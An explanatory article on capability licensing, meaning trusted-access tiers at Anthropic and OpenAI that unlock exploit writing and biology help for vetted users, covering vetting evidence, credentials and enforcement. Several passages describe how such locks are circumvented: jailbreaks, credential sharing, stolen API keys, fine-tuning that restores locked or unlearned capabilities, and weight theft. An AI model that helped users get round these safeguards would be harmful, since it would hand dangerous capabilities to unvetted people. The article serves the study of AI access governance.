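# Capability licensing for AI models: restricting model features to licensed users

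## What a capability licence is and what a scheme needs

A capability licence is a machine-checkable permission that lets a particular person, organisation or computer use an ability of an AI model that other users cannot. These abilities are mostly dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, such as writing code that breaks into a computer system or giving expert help in virology. Companies call their schemes trusted access or verification programmes, while researchers use the terms access control and feature locking. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran such schemes for both cybersecurity and biology.

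OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a request in which the user points the model to the public description of a serious flaw in a widely used web framework and asks for a working program that exploits it. A security tester hired by a company needs such a program to check whether the company's fix works. An attacker needs it to target everyone who has not yet fixed the flaw. Both would type the same prompt and need the same code. Asking them to explain themselves in the prompt does not help much, since the attacker can give the tester's explanation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) finds this weakness in every safety system that infers the user's situation from the user's own words.

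A provider that looks only at the text therefore has to serve both people or refuse both. To avoid this, OpenAI's model refuses by default and offers harmless substitutes, such as a scanner for affected versions, but it writes the exploit for a user whom OpenAI has verified as a defender. If the same defender asks the model to run the exploit against a live target, it refuses, because that request needs a higher level of access.

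A capability licence can be confused with a copyright or open-source licence, which is a legal text that sets terms for copying, changing and using a work. The text doesn't enforce its own terms, so if somebody downloads a model under terms that forbid hacking and then hacks with it, the owner must discover the breach and go to court. A capability licence keeps the ability locked until an automated check confirms that the user's permission is valid. It most resembles a product key. Software vendors have long sold one version of a program and used product keys to unlock premium features for customers who paid for them.

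A capability licence divides up a single model, whereas a subscription usually buys access to a better one. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), a study of how to sell model features one by one, describes the usual subscription arrangement, in which free users get a basic model and subscribers an advanced one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products in the title are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open only to paying customers, but payment just entitles them to apply.

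### The parts of a scheme

Every scheme has to supply six things, under whatever names:

- A defined capability. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use "capability" loosely for being able to do one kind of task, and call a set of capabilities a capability profile. A licence opens a profile. The old security principle of least privilege holds that the profile should contain only what the holder's work requires.
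- An issuer, which decides who receives a licence. This is usually the AI company and sometimes a government.
- A credential, which the holder presents as proof: a login, a key or a signed file.
- An enforcement point, where a machine checks the credential. It can sit on the provider's server, in the model or on the chip.
- A lock, the technical means that withholds the capability from everyone else.
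- A way to monitor what holders do and to revoke the licence.

The enforcement point performs two easily confused checks: authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which establishes what that party may do. Someone with a stolen login passes authentication and can then do whatever the real holder is authorised to do. If the enforcement point cannot look the holder up in the issuer's records, the credential can be a file with a digital signature. Only the issuer's secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it with the matching public key, so a forged or altered file will fail verification.

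He and colleagues write the arrangement as a function of a feature and a client. The output is a proper response if the client is authorised to use that feature, and a refusal otherwise. The feature is hard to identify because users do not label their requests, so a scheme needs a way to work out which capability a request calls on. Often this is a classifier, a separate model that sorts requests or answers into categories and can trigger a block.

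Suppose the hired tester's firm uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into three access tiers, and exploit development falls in the middle one, Red Team Access. The firm applies to Anthropic, the issuer, which approves it. The firm also needs a second approval, because the ordinary grant covers only work on the holder's own systems and the tester works for clients. An administrator at the firm then attaches the grant to one workspace, a partitioned part of the firm's account, and adds the tester to it. Anthropic requires the firm to turn off API keys in that workspace. These are strings of characters that programs use in place of a login, and they are easy to copy and share.

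When the tester asks for the exploit, the servers that run the model apply the safeguards set by the workspace's tier. For this tier Anthropic has relaxed the classifiers that would normally block exploit code, so the tester gets an answer. If a colleague sends the same words from another of the firm's workspaces, the usual safeguards apply. Anthropic generally retains enrolled customers' data to watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations. Some terms are enforced without human judgement. The tier allows 75 users, and if the firm adds a seventy-sixth, every workspace loses access until the number comes down.

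A provider can't tell from the tester's login whose systems the exploit will hit, or whether their owner agreed. OpenAI says that before it widens access, it must be more confident about the user's identity, the systems under test, and the permission to test them. A credential is direct evidence of identity, but for the other two, a provider relies largely on the holder's promises and on monitoring.

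A scheme can have the same parts but use a change to the model, rather than a classifier, as the lock. In the design of He and colleagues, the client pays for a feature, and an authorisation module adds it to the client's profile. When a request comes in, an access-control module reads the profile and attaches adapters that make the model refuse everything the client has not bought. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour and can be attached or removed without altering the underlying model. Developers make adapters by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples.

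### Two purposes, two kinds of failure

Some schemes exist to prevent misuse and others to sell premium features. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Its countermeasures include restricting dangerous models to vetted groups of users and vetted uses. In a commercial scheme, anyone who pays can use a premium feature such as mathematics.

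The technical requirements look similar. A lock, according to He and colleagues, should refuse requests for locked features, preserve the performance of unlocked ones, resist evasive prompts and credential sharing, and work with many features and clients. Their own lock refused every ordinary request for a locked feature and reduced the performance of unlocked features by at most 7%, and at most 5% of attacks on it succeeded.

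Whether 5% is a good figure depends on the purpose. A lock on a premium feature protects revenue, and it fails when enough customers bypass it to hurt sales. Few people will try dozens of contorted prompts to avoid paying for a coding feature, so the provider can tolerate some leakage. It should worry more about the 7%, which affects paying customers. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen is more patient and may need to succeed only once. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, fourteen attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that monitors use may close the account before the fourteenth, which is one reason monitoring matters so much more in a scheme against misuse.

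Wrongful refusals can also do more harm than they do with ordinary paid features, where a customer who is locked out asks for a refund. A defender who cannot get an exploit tested may leave a hole open in a system other people depend on. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) lists reducing this friction for good-faith work as an aim of the scheme, alongside preventing malicious activity. It notes that even "find vulnerabilities in my code" can precede either a repair or an attack.

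In practice, one access restriction often serves both commercial and safety purposes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as the labs' strategy for controlling their most cyber-capable models while still commercialising them, and noted that it gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the most advanced tools. Such a company has a commercial reason to approve applicants and a safety reason to reject some, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason decided a given case.

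### What the adversary holds

The strength of any lock depends on what access the attacker has to the model. People with black-box access send prompts to a service and receive answers, while the weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model, stay on the provider's machines. People with weights access have those numbers themselves.

A black-box adversary can rephrase a request, try jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a refusal) or use someone else's login, but cannot switch off a classifier that runs on the provider's server. An adversary with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the classifier, login or record of use. Only a lock inside the weights still restricts them, and fine-tuning may remove it. He and colleagues report that earlier researchers reactivated locked features by fine-tuning, and they claim robustness for their own lock only in the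 black-box setting.

The boundary between black-box access and access to the weights is less clean than the terms suggest. He and colleagues also test against an adversary who has only black-box access to the target but owns an identical copy, including the lock, and can rehearse attacks on it. Many providers let customers fine-tune models through the service, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that small amounts of data are often enough to adapt a model to malicious ends. A provider that sells fine-tuning thus gives its black-box customers a tool that normally comes with the weights. Theft of the weights removes the boundary altogether, which is why Shah and colleagues treat securing them as a separate defence alongside access restrictions.

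Locks can be judged against what Roland and colleagues call the gold standard, which is to train a separate model for each capability profile and leave out the data that would produce the unwanted capabilities. An attacker can extract little from a model that never saw that data, even if they have the weights. But this approach is expensive because each profile needs its own training run. According to He and colleagues, a provider that wants to sell N features in any combination needs 2^N − 1 models, or 1,023 for ten features.

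Cheaper locks approximate this, and many hide a capability without removing it. Roland and colleagues note that refusal training and classifiers restrict a model's outputs but leave the capability intact. Fine-tuning on a few examples often reverses unlearning, which is further training meant to delete a capability. Researchers therefore test a lock by elicitation, which means trying to bring back the apparently missing ability by prompting or retraining. The result depends on how hard they try. Roland and colleagues allowed their simulated attacker 512 stretches of text, about half a million tokens (word fragments). They expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would partly recover the capability even from models trained without the relevant material. A good lock therefore makes it harder, possibly much harder, for someone who has the weights to recover a capability,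 but it cannot prevent recovery permanently.

### From proposal to product

In 2024 little of this existed outside research papers. Reuel and colleagues surveyed unsolved technical problems in AI governance and asked how to detect reliably that a request calls on a dual-use capability, and how a user's verified identity could be used to control access to such capabilities. Their example was a cybersecurity professional who uses a model to find and patch flaws. They described proposals for authorisation as "currently hypothetical" and asked for demonstrations of how a scheme might work in practice.

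Wybitul responded in 2025 with a conceptual framework, and the companies followed with products. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Two months later, Anthropic kept its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI added the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in May, and Anthropic opened its three tiers to applicants in October. OpenAI also restricts access in biology. Vetted organisations can apply through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers for a specialised model, each with its own biological safeguards.

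These programmes show that verified identity can be used to control access at commercial scale, which settles the survey's second question in practice. The first question is still partly open, since Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work that their tier allows. All of the programmes rely on black-box access, through the company's own service or a cloud partner's, so none of them licenses a capability in a model whose weights the customer holds. Reuel and colleagues also raised that case in their chapter on hardware, where they asked how to make sure that a model's weights run only with a licence that the chip itself has verified.

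## Who receives a licence, and on what evidence

Issuers decide most applications from what the applicant submits, and they ask for more evidence when the capability is more dangerous. For defensive cybersecurity work, Anthropic and OpenAI check the applicant's identity and ask how they will use the model. For exploit development, both deal almost entirely with organisations, and Anthropic publishes a list of the certificates and registrations it accepts.

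### Anthropic's three tiers

The Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic split it into three tiers and extended it to its Mythos models. Most programmers do not need any of the tiers, because the generally available models will review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts for any user. The programme is for people whose security work is interrupted by the safeguards. Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved user who asks about pathogens faces the same restrictions as everyone else.

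The upper tiers are built around penetration tests, which are attempted break-ins that the system's owner has authorised, and red teams, which carry out these tests by imitating real attackers.

| Tier | Work it opens | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
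| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Penetration testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None set |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the systems banks use to transfer money to each other. Running a power grid does not qualify a company for it, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. An applicant has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and list the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each application together.

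Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. For example, a team with a licence to test a power grid may not use Claude to damage it. Anthropic also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, but users can evade that rule by not stating their intent.

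An organisation applies once, through an administrator of its account. The administrator gives Anthropic the organisation's details, including its legal name, address and business registration number, and a government photo ID. The ID must be the physical document, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Independent researchers, bug bounty hunters (who earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies) and maintainers of open-source software can apply as individuals, with the ID but no organisation details. Every applicant describes their security work and accepts the terms, and organisations also attest to certain security controls, such as how staff log in. Defense Access has no further requirements.

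For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the type of organisation applying. A company with its own red team must first prove that it has a serious security programme, using the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate, an auditor's SOC 2 Type II report, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least twelve months. It must also give the team's name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it must provide one piece of evidence of the team's skill, which can be testers' recognised certificates in offensive security, published research or conference talks, or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed. Government red teams submit the same material except the proof of a security programme.

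A specialist testing firm has a shorter list, and any one of these in the firm's own name will do:

- a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may add entries to CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw
- an accreditation for security testing, such as CREST, the British government's CHECK scheme or the American FedRAMP programme.

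A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify if it meets four conditions. Its business registration must be at least a year old, it must have public information about its testing services, and at least two of its testers must hold certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past year.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register or certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A company's application doesn't cover the outside testers it relies on, so the testing firm has to submit its own.

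An applicant can match one of these descriptions and still fail. Anthropic explained in its October guidance that it also considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that somebody diverts the capability or compels the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. A tester's certificate is little evidence on these points, because they concern the applicant's surroundings. An unsuccessful applicant can try again after seven days.

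### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with individuals and later added levels of access. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's account two months later, individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while a limited set of organisations worked with more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, with a new model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, available at the highest tier. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May, OpenAI offered three levels of access: ordinary GPT‑5.5, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for specialised work, at first in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

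In August, OpenAI added two access tiers to Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue covers defensive work with general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red covers exploit validation and security testing with models trained for cybersecurity. On 5 November, OpenAI added a stronger specialised model (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). A Red licence does not include this model, which requires separate approval. In practice this creates a third tier above Red, although OpenAI doesn't call it one.

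Individuals' access has narrowed over the same months. The August announcement described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November individuals could apply only for Blue, though OpenAI acknowledged that some had Red access as an exception. Blue still reduces refusals on GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol and two of the GPT‑6 models, but on GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, the newest models in OpenAI's table, Blue holders get the same safeguards as ordinary users.

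An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan and a physical security key. After these account checks, Persona, an identity-verification company, checks the applicant's identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check covers a government ID, bank-style know-your-customer screening, and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI warns that passing all the checks does not guarantee approval.

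Organisations apply through a separate process, described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The owner of a company's account applies for Blue, or asks an OpenAI account representative about Red. Persona may then email the company's contact for a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate equivalent of an ID check. OpenAI then decides internally whether the company is eligible and suitable. This process may replace the identity checks that an individual would go through, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide.

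OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. These factors are vaguer than Anthropic's lists, and an applicant can't tell from them which document would be enough. The last factor measures how much good a licence would do, which has little to do with the applicant's honesty. It will usually favour a large security vendor over a lone researcher. A contract with OpenAI or a purchase from it does not guarantee access.

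### Serving customers with a licensed model

Both companies license the holder's own security work and treat work for customers separately. Anthropic's basic approval also covers the holder's independent bug bounty research. To do client work, a firm needs a second approval for each service or product, and Anthropic may remove firms from the programme for doing that work without approval.

How easily a firm gets this approval depends on how directly its customers can use the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and review the results, and the customer receives only the finished work, such as a report. Anthropic accepts these applications and aims to answer within about a week. The firm explains who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a company officer who signs off on the arrangement.

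A constrained product is a tool, such as a code scanner, that runs on Claude but gives the customer no way to direct the model or see its raw output. In early October Anthropic was only collecting expressions of interest in such products. By December it was accepting applications, but only for defensive products from firms that let Anthropic retain the data. Anthropic does not yet accept unconstrained products, which include anything that lets the customer write prompts.

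According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest risk comes from users with direct access, who can try to steer the model towards something harmful. If a product returns only a patch or a security alert, its user can't ask for an exploit. Some risk remains, since a skilled reader can work out from a patch where the flaw was. But a product with an open prompt would give the capability to people Anthropic has never vetted, because its checks on the firm don't cover the firm's users.

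OpenAI sets a similar limit. It bars Daybreak holders from using their access for customers and sends firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, PwC, CrowdStrike and Cisco. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners do not pass their model access on to customers. They can instead offer products with bounded workflows and curated outputs, or managed services in which their own trained staff operate the model. These two routes closely match the ones Anthropic offers.

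### Selected partners: Project Glasswing and GPT-Rosalind

Anthropic itself picked the organisations in Project Glasswing, to give defenders of important software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had models like Mythos. In June, CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that about 150 organisations were joining the original 50 or so. The first group included Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The second group filled gaps in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that the new partners were in more than 15 countries and that each had to meet strict security requirements before receiving access.

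Selection of this kind relies more on reputation and importance than on submitted evidence. Microsoft, for example, does not need a certificate to show that many people depend on its software. Anthropic is now moving Glasswing's members into Specialized Access without requiring new approval for current models, so the highest tier contains both organisations that Anthropic picked and organisations that applied.

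Access to OpenAI's biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, also combines selection and application. OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners with approved missions in public health or biodefence, and opened a sponsored programme for developers of defensive tools, according to its announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The announcement doesn't give the total number of participants. Those it names include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA; Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory; the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory; and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

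OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* is open to qualified applicants worldwide. Applicants who already have a tool explain how the model would improve it, what support they need and how the result would make society more resilient. Businesses go through a separate route, which OpenAI describes as a governance review, while government and public-health teams request reviewed access for work with a clear public benefit. In this programme, OpenAI judges the merit of a project, much as a research funder would. A cybersecurity applicant, by contrast, describes a line of work and may not yet know which systems it will involve.

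### What the evidence can prove

An issuer would like to know five things about an applicant, and documents are good evidence for only some of them.

| Question | What documents and registers can show | What rests largely on the applicant's word |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A photo ID, with a selfie, ties a person to a name | That the same person will be using the account later |
| Employer | A registration number shows that the company exists; a company email address ties the applicant to it | That the colleagues added afterwards are suitable |
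| Professional standing | Public registers confirm accreditations, certificates and credited discoveries | The team's size and the content of redacted reports |
| Purpose | Published work and advertised services make a stated purpose plausible | What the holder will actually do |
| Authority over the target | A contract or client reference shows that somebody authorised an earlier job | That the owner has authorised the next one |

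Identity is the easiest thing to establish about an applicant, because governments already issue identity documents and verification companies can check them at scale. Checking identity also has some deterrent value, since the issuer then has the name and face of anyone who misuses a licence. But it reveals little about an applicant's intentions, since many criminals have valid passports.

A company's registration shows that it exists, but not that its staff are trustworthy. Anthropic collects identity details for the organisation and the person who applies. An administrator then adds the other users. For Red Team Access, those users must belong to the team named in the application, and the organisation must attest that it runs background checks. Anthropic therefore relies on the employer to vet most of the licence's users. This is reasonable for a bank or an established testing firm, which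 already screens staff who work on sensitive systems. The employer's checks provide no assurance if somebody set up the company to obtain a licence.

The most useful evidence on Anthropic's list is professional standing. A CVE catalogue credit for discovering a vulnerability, or an accreditation from CREST, comes from a third party with no stake in the application, and Anthropic can look it up. Such a record takes time to build, and its owner would have something to lose if caught misusing the model. But it is evidence of skill and reputation, and a person who can find and report a flaw could also sell one. The redacted reports are weaker evidence because the applicant wrote them and has removed many of the details a reviewer would need to check them.

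No document can prove how an applicant will use a model, because that use lies in the future. An issuer can at best check whether the stated purpose fits the rest of the application. If a firm has advertised penetration tests for years, it probably does want help with them. OpenAI asks for identification and a professional use case in *Request Daybreak Access*, its intake form for organisations. It acknowledges there that these measures will not prevent all misuse, and relies on them to work alongside its other safeguards.

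Authority over the target is different, because a document could often prove it. Professional testers usually work under a signed contract or letter from the client that names the systems and dates. An issuer could ask for that document before each job. Anthropic instead asks in-house and government teams to confirm, once and in general terms, that somebody with authority approves every test. A small firm may submit a recent contract, but this shows only that one client hired it for one job. OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to systems that holders own or have explicit permission to test, and makes holders responsible for staying within that limit.

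There are practical reasons for this, since a firm may run hundreds of tests a year, clients treat the documents as confidential, and the issuer would have to check that each signatory controls the systems being tested. Still, the owner's consent, which separates a penetration test from a crime, is among the least well verified facts. OpenAI goes somewhat further with its partners, for whom the safeguards can include a defined testing scope for each engagement.

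### Who is shut out

Any scheme that relies on accreditation favours people who already have it. Independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later fix, but they have no annual report or red team to point to. Small firms may do excellent work without an audit, which costs money whether or not it makes them more secure. CHECK and FedRAMP are national schemes, so they are of little use to a tester in Nairobi or Lima. If the licensed models make their users much faster, established firms gain a larger advantage, and software that only outsiders examine gets less attention. A company that grants licences selectively can hardly avoid favouring some applicants over others, although Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, Axios reported.

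Individuals have a tier of their own, which is a good answer to this objection for defensive work, especially at Anthropic. A bug bounty hunter with a passport and a paid plan can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In April, Axios contrasted Anthropic's small circle of Mythos users with OpenAI's plans to admit thousands of individuals. The positions have since partly reversed, because OpenAI's individual tier no longer reduces refusals on its newest models.

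The reply fails for offensive work, because neither company has an ordinary route for an individual to get a licence to develop exploits, however good their record. A researcher who needs a working exploit to convince a sceptical vendor that a flaw is serious may have to write it without the model's help or join a firm. Defense Access covers vulnerability validation, so some of this work may be allowed, but exploit development itself belongs to the tier above.

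The alternative evidence that Anthropic accepts helps small firms more. Credit in the CVE catalogue is the most widely accessible item on the list, because a researcher in any country can earn it by finding a flaw and reporting it properly, with no audit or membership fee. On paper, a consultant with a one-person company could qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit in the company's name, provided the company also meets the security requirements. Without that credit the consultant could not qualify, because the route for smaller firms requires two certified testers and a year of registration.

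If a firm applies for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access, Anthropic grants it Defense Access while reviewing the rest of the application. This provisional access mainly helps when reviews take longer than the two-week target. A firm that can never produce the evidence for Red Team Access stays in the lower tier.

The companies have also put money into wider access. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services, and Anthropic's August announcement set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Subsidies help hospitals and volunteer projects that would struggle to pay for a licence, but they do not change who is eligible. A water utility does not have to apply for anything to buy a scanner that a partner has built on a licensed model. But a tool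 that only returns patches is of little use to a researcher who wants to explore an unfamiliar class of flaw.

None of these replies fully answers the objection about countries. International certificates and CVE credits help a foreign firm prove its skill, but if Anthropic is concerned that the local government could compel access, no document from the firm would remove that concern. The concern is legitimate, since a state that can force a company to open its account effectively holds the licence too. But acting on it means refusing competent defenders in some places for reasons they cannot change. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, in the United States and abroad.

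It is hard to judge how often these rules exclude people who should qualify, because neither company's programme guidance gives refusal rates, either overall or by country or type of applicant. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a member of several months' standing describes opening a new account to meet a security requirement. The member says they passed the identity check, then received a message that either their identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible, without being told which. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but applicants who don't know which test they failed can't tell what better evidence to send. Anthropic's offer to reconsider after seven days is more useful because the company lists the evidence that applicants to the upper tiers should provide.

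Looser rules would also have a drawback, because evidence that an honest newcomer can easily provide is often easy for a patient attacker to provide too. Smaller testing firms are probably the easiest applicants to imitate. A criminal group with money could register a company, put up a website, hire two certified testers and wait a year. The conditions would keep out opportunists and slow down the group, but an honest firm that opened last month would face the same one-year wait.

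## How a licence is encoded and checked

After an issuer approves an applicant, software has to verify that approval every time the holder uses the model. The simplest way is for the provider's server to look up the holder in the provider's own database, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. This relies only on the provider's records and the holder's login. A signed file can be checked offline, but the issuer then has to trust the device that reads it. A cryptographic proof can show that a user is approved without revealing which approved person they are, but security then depends on how well the issuer vetted people beforehand.

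### Grants in the provider's database

Anthropic also lets customers attach a grant outside a workspace. On the Enterprise plan, the grant goes to a custom role, which an administrator assigns to chosen groups of staff. The Team plan has no such divisions, so a grant covers everyone in the organisation. A company that uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud first links its cloud account, and its administrator proves control of that account by completing a setup step inside it.

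Neither company allows a grant on the default workspace or project (OpenAI's name for a partition of an account). Programs not assigned elsewhere tend to end up in the default, so a grant there could license software by accident.

OpenAI's Daybreak controls are off by default, even for approved organisations. An owner of the organisation must turn them on for a project or a role, and the user must then ask for the access when making a request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user does this with a toggle. In the API, which programs use to call the model, the program sets a field named access_programs.cyber to Blue, Red or standard. According to OpenAI's onboarding guide, an API request gets reduced refusals only if the organisation holds the tier, an owner has enabled it for the project, the key belongs to that project, and the chosen model supports it. By default, GPT‑6 Cyber also requires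 the request to come from a network address on an approved list.

With so many conditions, a refusal is hard to interpret. According to the guide, the cause may be an eligibility problem, an old key, the wrong model or a policy limit. But the conditions also keep a holder's everyday requests under the standard safeguards, and they prevent a program with no security role from gaining the capability just because its owner has a licence.

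A database can also apply rules that would be awkward to write into a file. According to OpenAI's overview of the tiers, a user with Blue gets reduced refusals on GPT‑6 Astra only if their organisation is also approved for Red. OpenAI can change that rule without sending anything to its customers. Changes that customers make to their own settings take about 10 minutes for a workspace and up to 15 for an API project. The provider can withdraw a licence by editing only its own record. However, the provider or a partner must run the model, and the provider can see who is making each request.

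### Replacing keys that never expire

A licence check can pass for someone who isn't the licensee, because an API key is a bearer credential, meaning that the server treats anyone who presents it as the holder. Developers often paste keys into code that later becomes public. SC Media reported that GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked credentials, counted 1,275,105 leaked AI-related secrets in 2025. Secrets for supporting tools were five times more likely to leak than those for core services such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Probably very few of either kind would have given access to a licensed capability.

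A leaked key can stay useful for years. In a January 2026 test described in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, more than 64% of credentials that had been valid in 2022 still worked. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaks, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the test was simple and the result is hard to dismiss. Companies often don't replace a leaked key, perhaps because they don't know it leaked or because replacing it would break something.

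Anthropic limits keys in licensed workspaces. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow none. The two higher tiers already ban keys, although their application checklist still includes an attestation that the firm replaces its keys every week. A seven-day limit is much better than no limit, but a thief who already knows what to ask for can still do a lot with a stolen key before it expires.

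The replacement is workload identity federation, which became generally available for Claude on 17 June, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A workload is a program that runs by itself, such as a scanner that checks a company's code every night. The company's cloud or login system already gives the scanner an identity, and the AI provider agrees to accept that identity in place of a key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* sets out the steps:

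1. An administrator tells Anthropic which identity system to trust, creates a service account (an identity for a program) and writes a rule about which programs may act as that account.
2. When the scanner runs, the company's identity system gives it a signed statement of what it is, valid for a short time.
3. The scanner sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature against the identity system's public keys and compares the contents with the rule.
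4. If they match, Anthropic returns a temporary token. The scanner attaches this to its requests and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

The administrator can set the token to last from 60 seconds to 24 hours, and the default is one hour. Anthropic also limits it to twice the time left on the signed statement, so a statement that expires in ten minutes produces a token that lasts at most twenty. OpenAI sets stricter limits, with tokens that last at most an hour and expire no later than the statement or certificate used to obtain them, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*.

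A thief who copies a token can still use it, though usually only for minutes or an hour, and the customer has no permanent AI key to lose. But Anthropic now depends on the customer's identity system, and will accept a false statement if an attacker can get that system to sign it.

A careless rule can do the same damage. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* allows a rule to end in a wildcard, which accepts any identity with a given beginning. If a company writes a rule that accepts every code repository under its name, anybody who can run a program from one of those repositories can use the service account. OpenAI recommends exact matches. Leftover keys are also a risk, because Anthropic's software libraries try federation only if they don't find an old API key. A company can therefore set up federation correctly and keep using the old key without noticing.

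An OpenAI customer can also use a certificate in place of a signed statement, but OpenAI does not check the standard lists of revoked certificates during the exchange. If somebody steals a certificate, the customer therefore has to block it in its OpenAI settings as well as revoke it.

The token only authenticates the program. OpenAI still applies its usual project and policy checks to each request, so it can withdraw a licence without waiting for the token to expire.

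### Logins for people

An attacker can set up a fake login page, collect a password and a one-time code, and pass both to the real site within seconds. A physical security key prevents this by using its private key to sign a challenge tied to the website's address, so a signature made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one.

OpenAI tightened its rules for individuals in stages. From 1 June 2026, individual users of its most capable cyber models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. At first they could use a software passkey, which is a login key stored on a phone or computer or in a password manager. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard, described a rule requiring a hardware-backed passkey from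 1 September. Biometric Update reported that members without one would return to ordinary model access. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide gives 1 October as the deadline for existing users.

The user must register at least one qualifying hardware key. Its private key cannot leave the device, whereas many software passkeys can be copied to other devices. During registration, the key sends signed information about its hardware model, which OpenAI uses to check that it qualifies. The user can keep other passkeys for signing in.

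A licensed user who turns off Advanced Account Security or removes their last qualifying key can lose approval. Correcting the settings does not restore it, and the user must verify their identity again and go through a new review. A user who has lost every key can start account recovery with a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours. Support staff can't bypass this process, so an attacker can't talk them into a reset, but an honest user who has also lost the recovery key may lose the account permanently.

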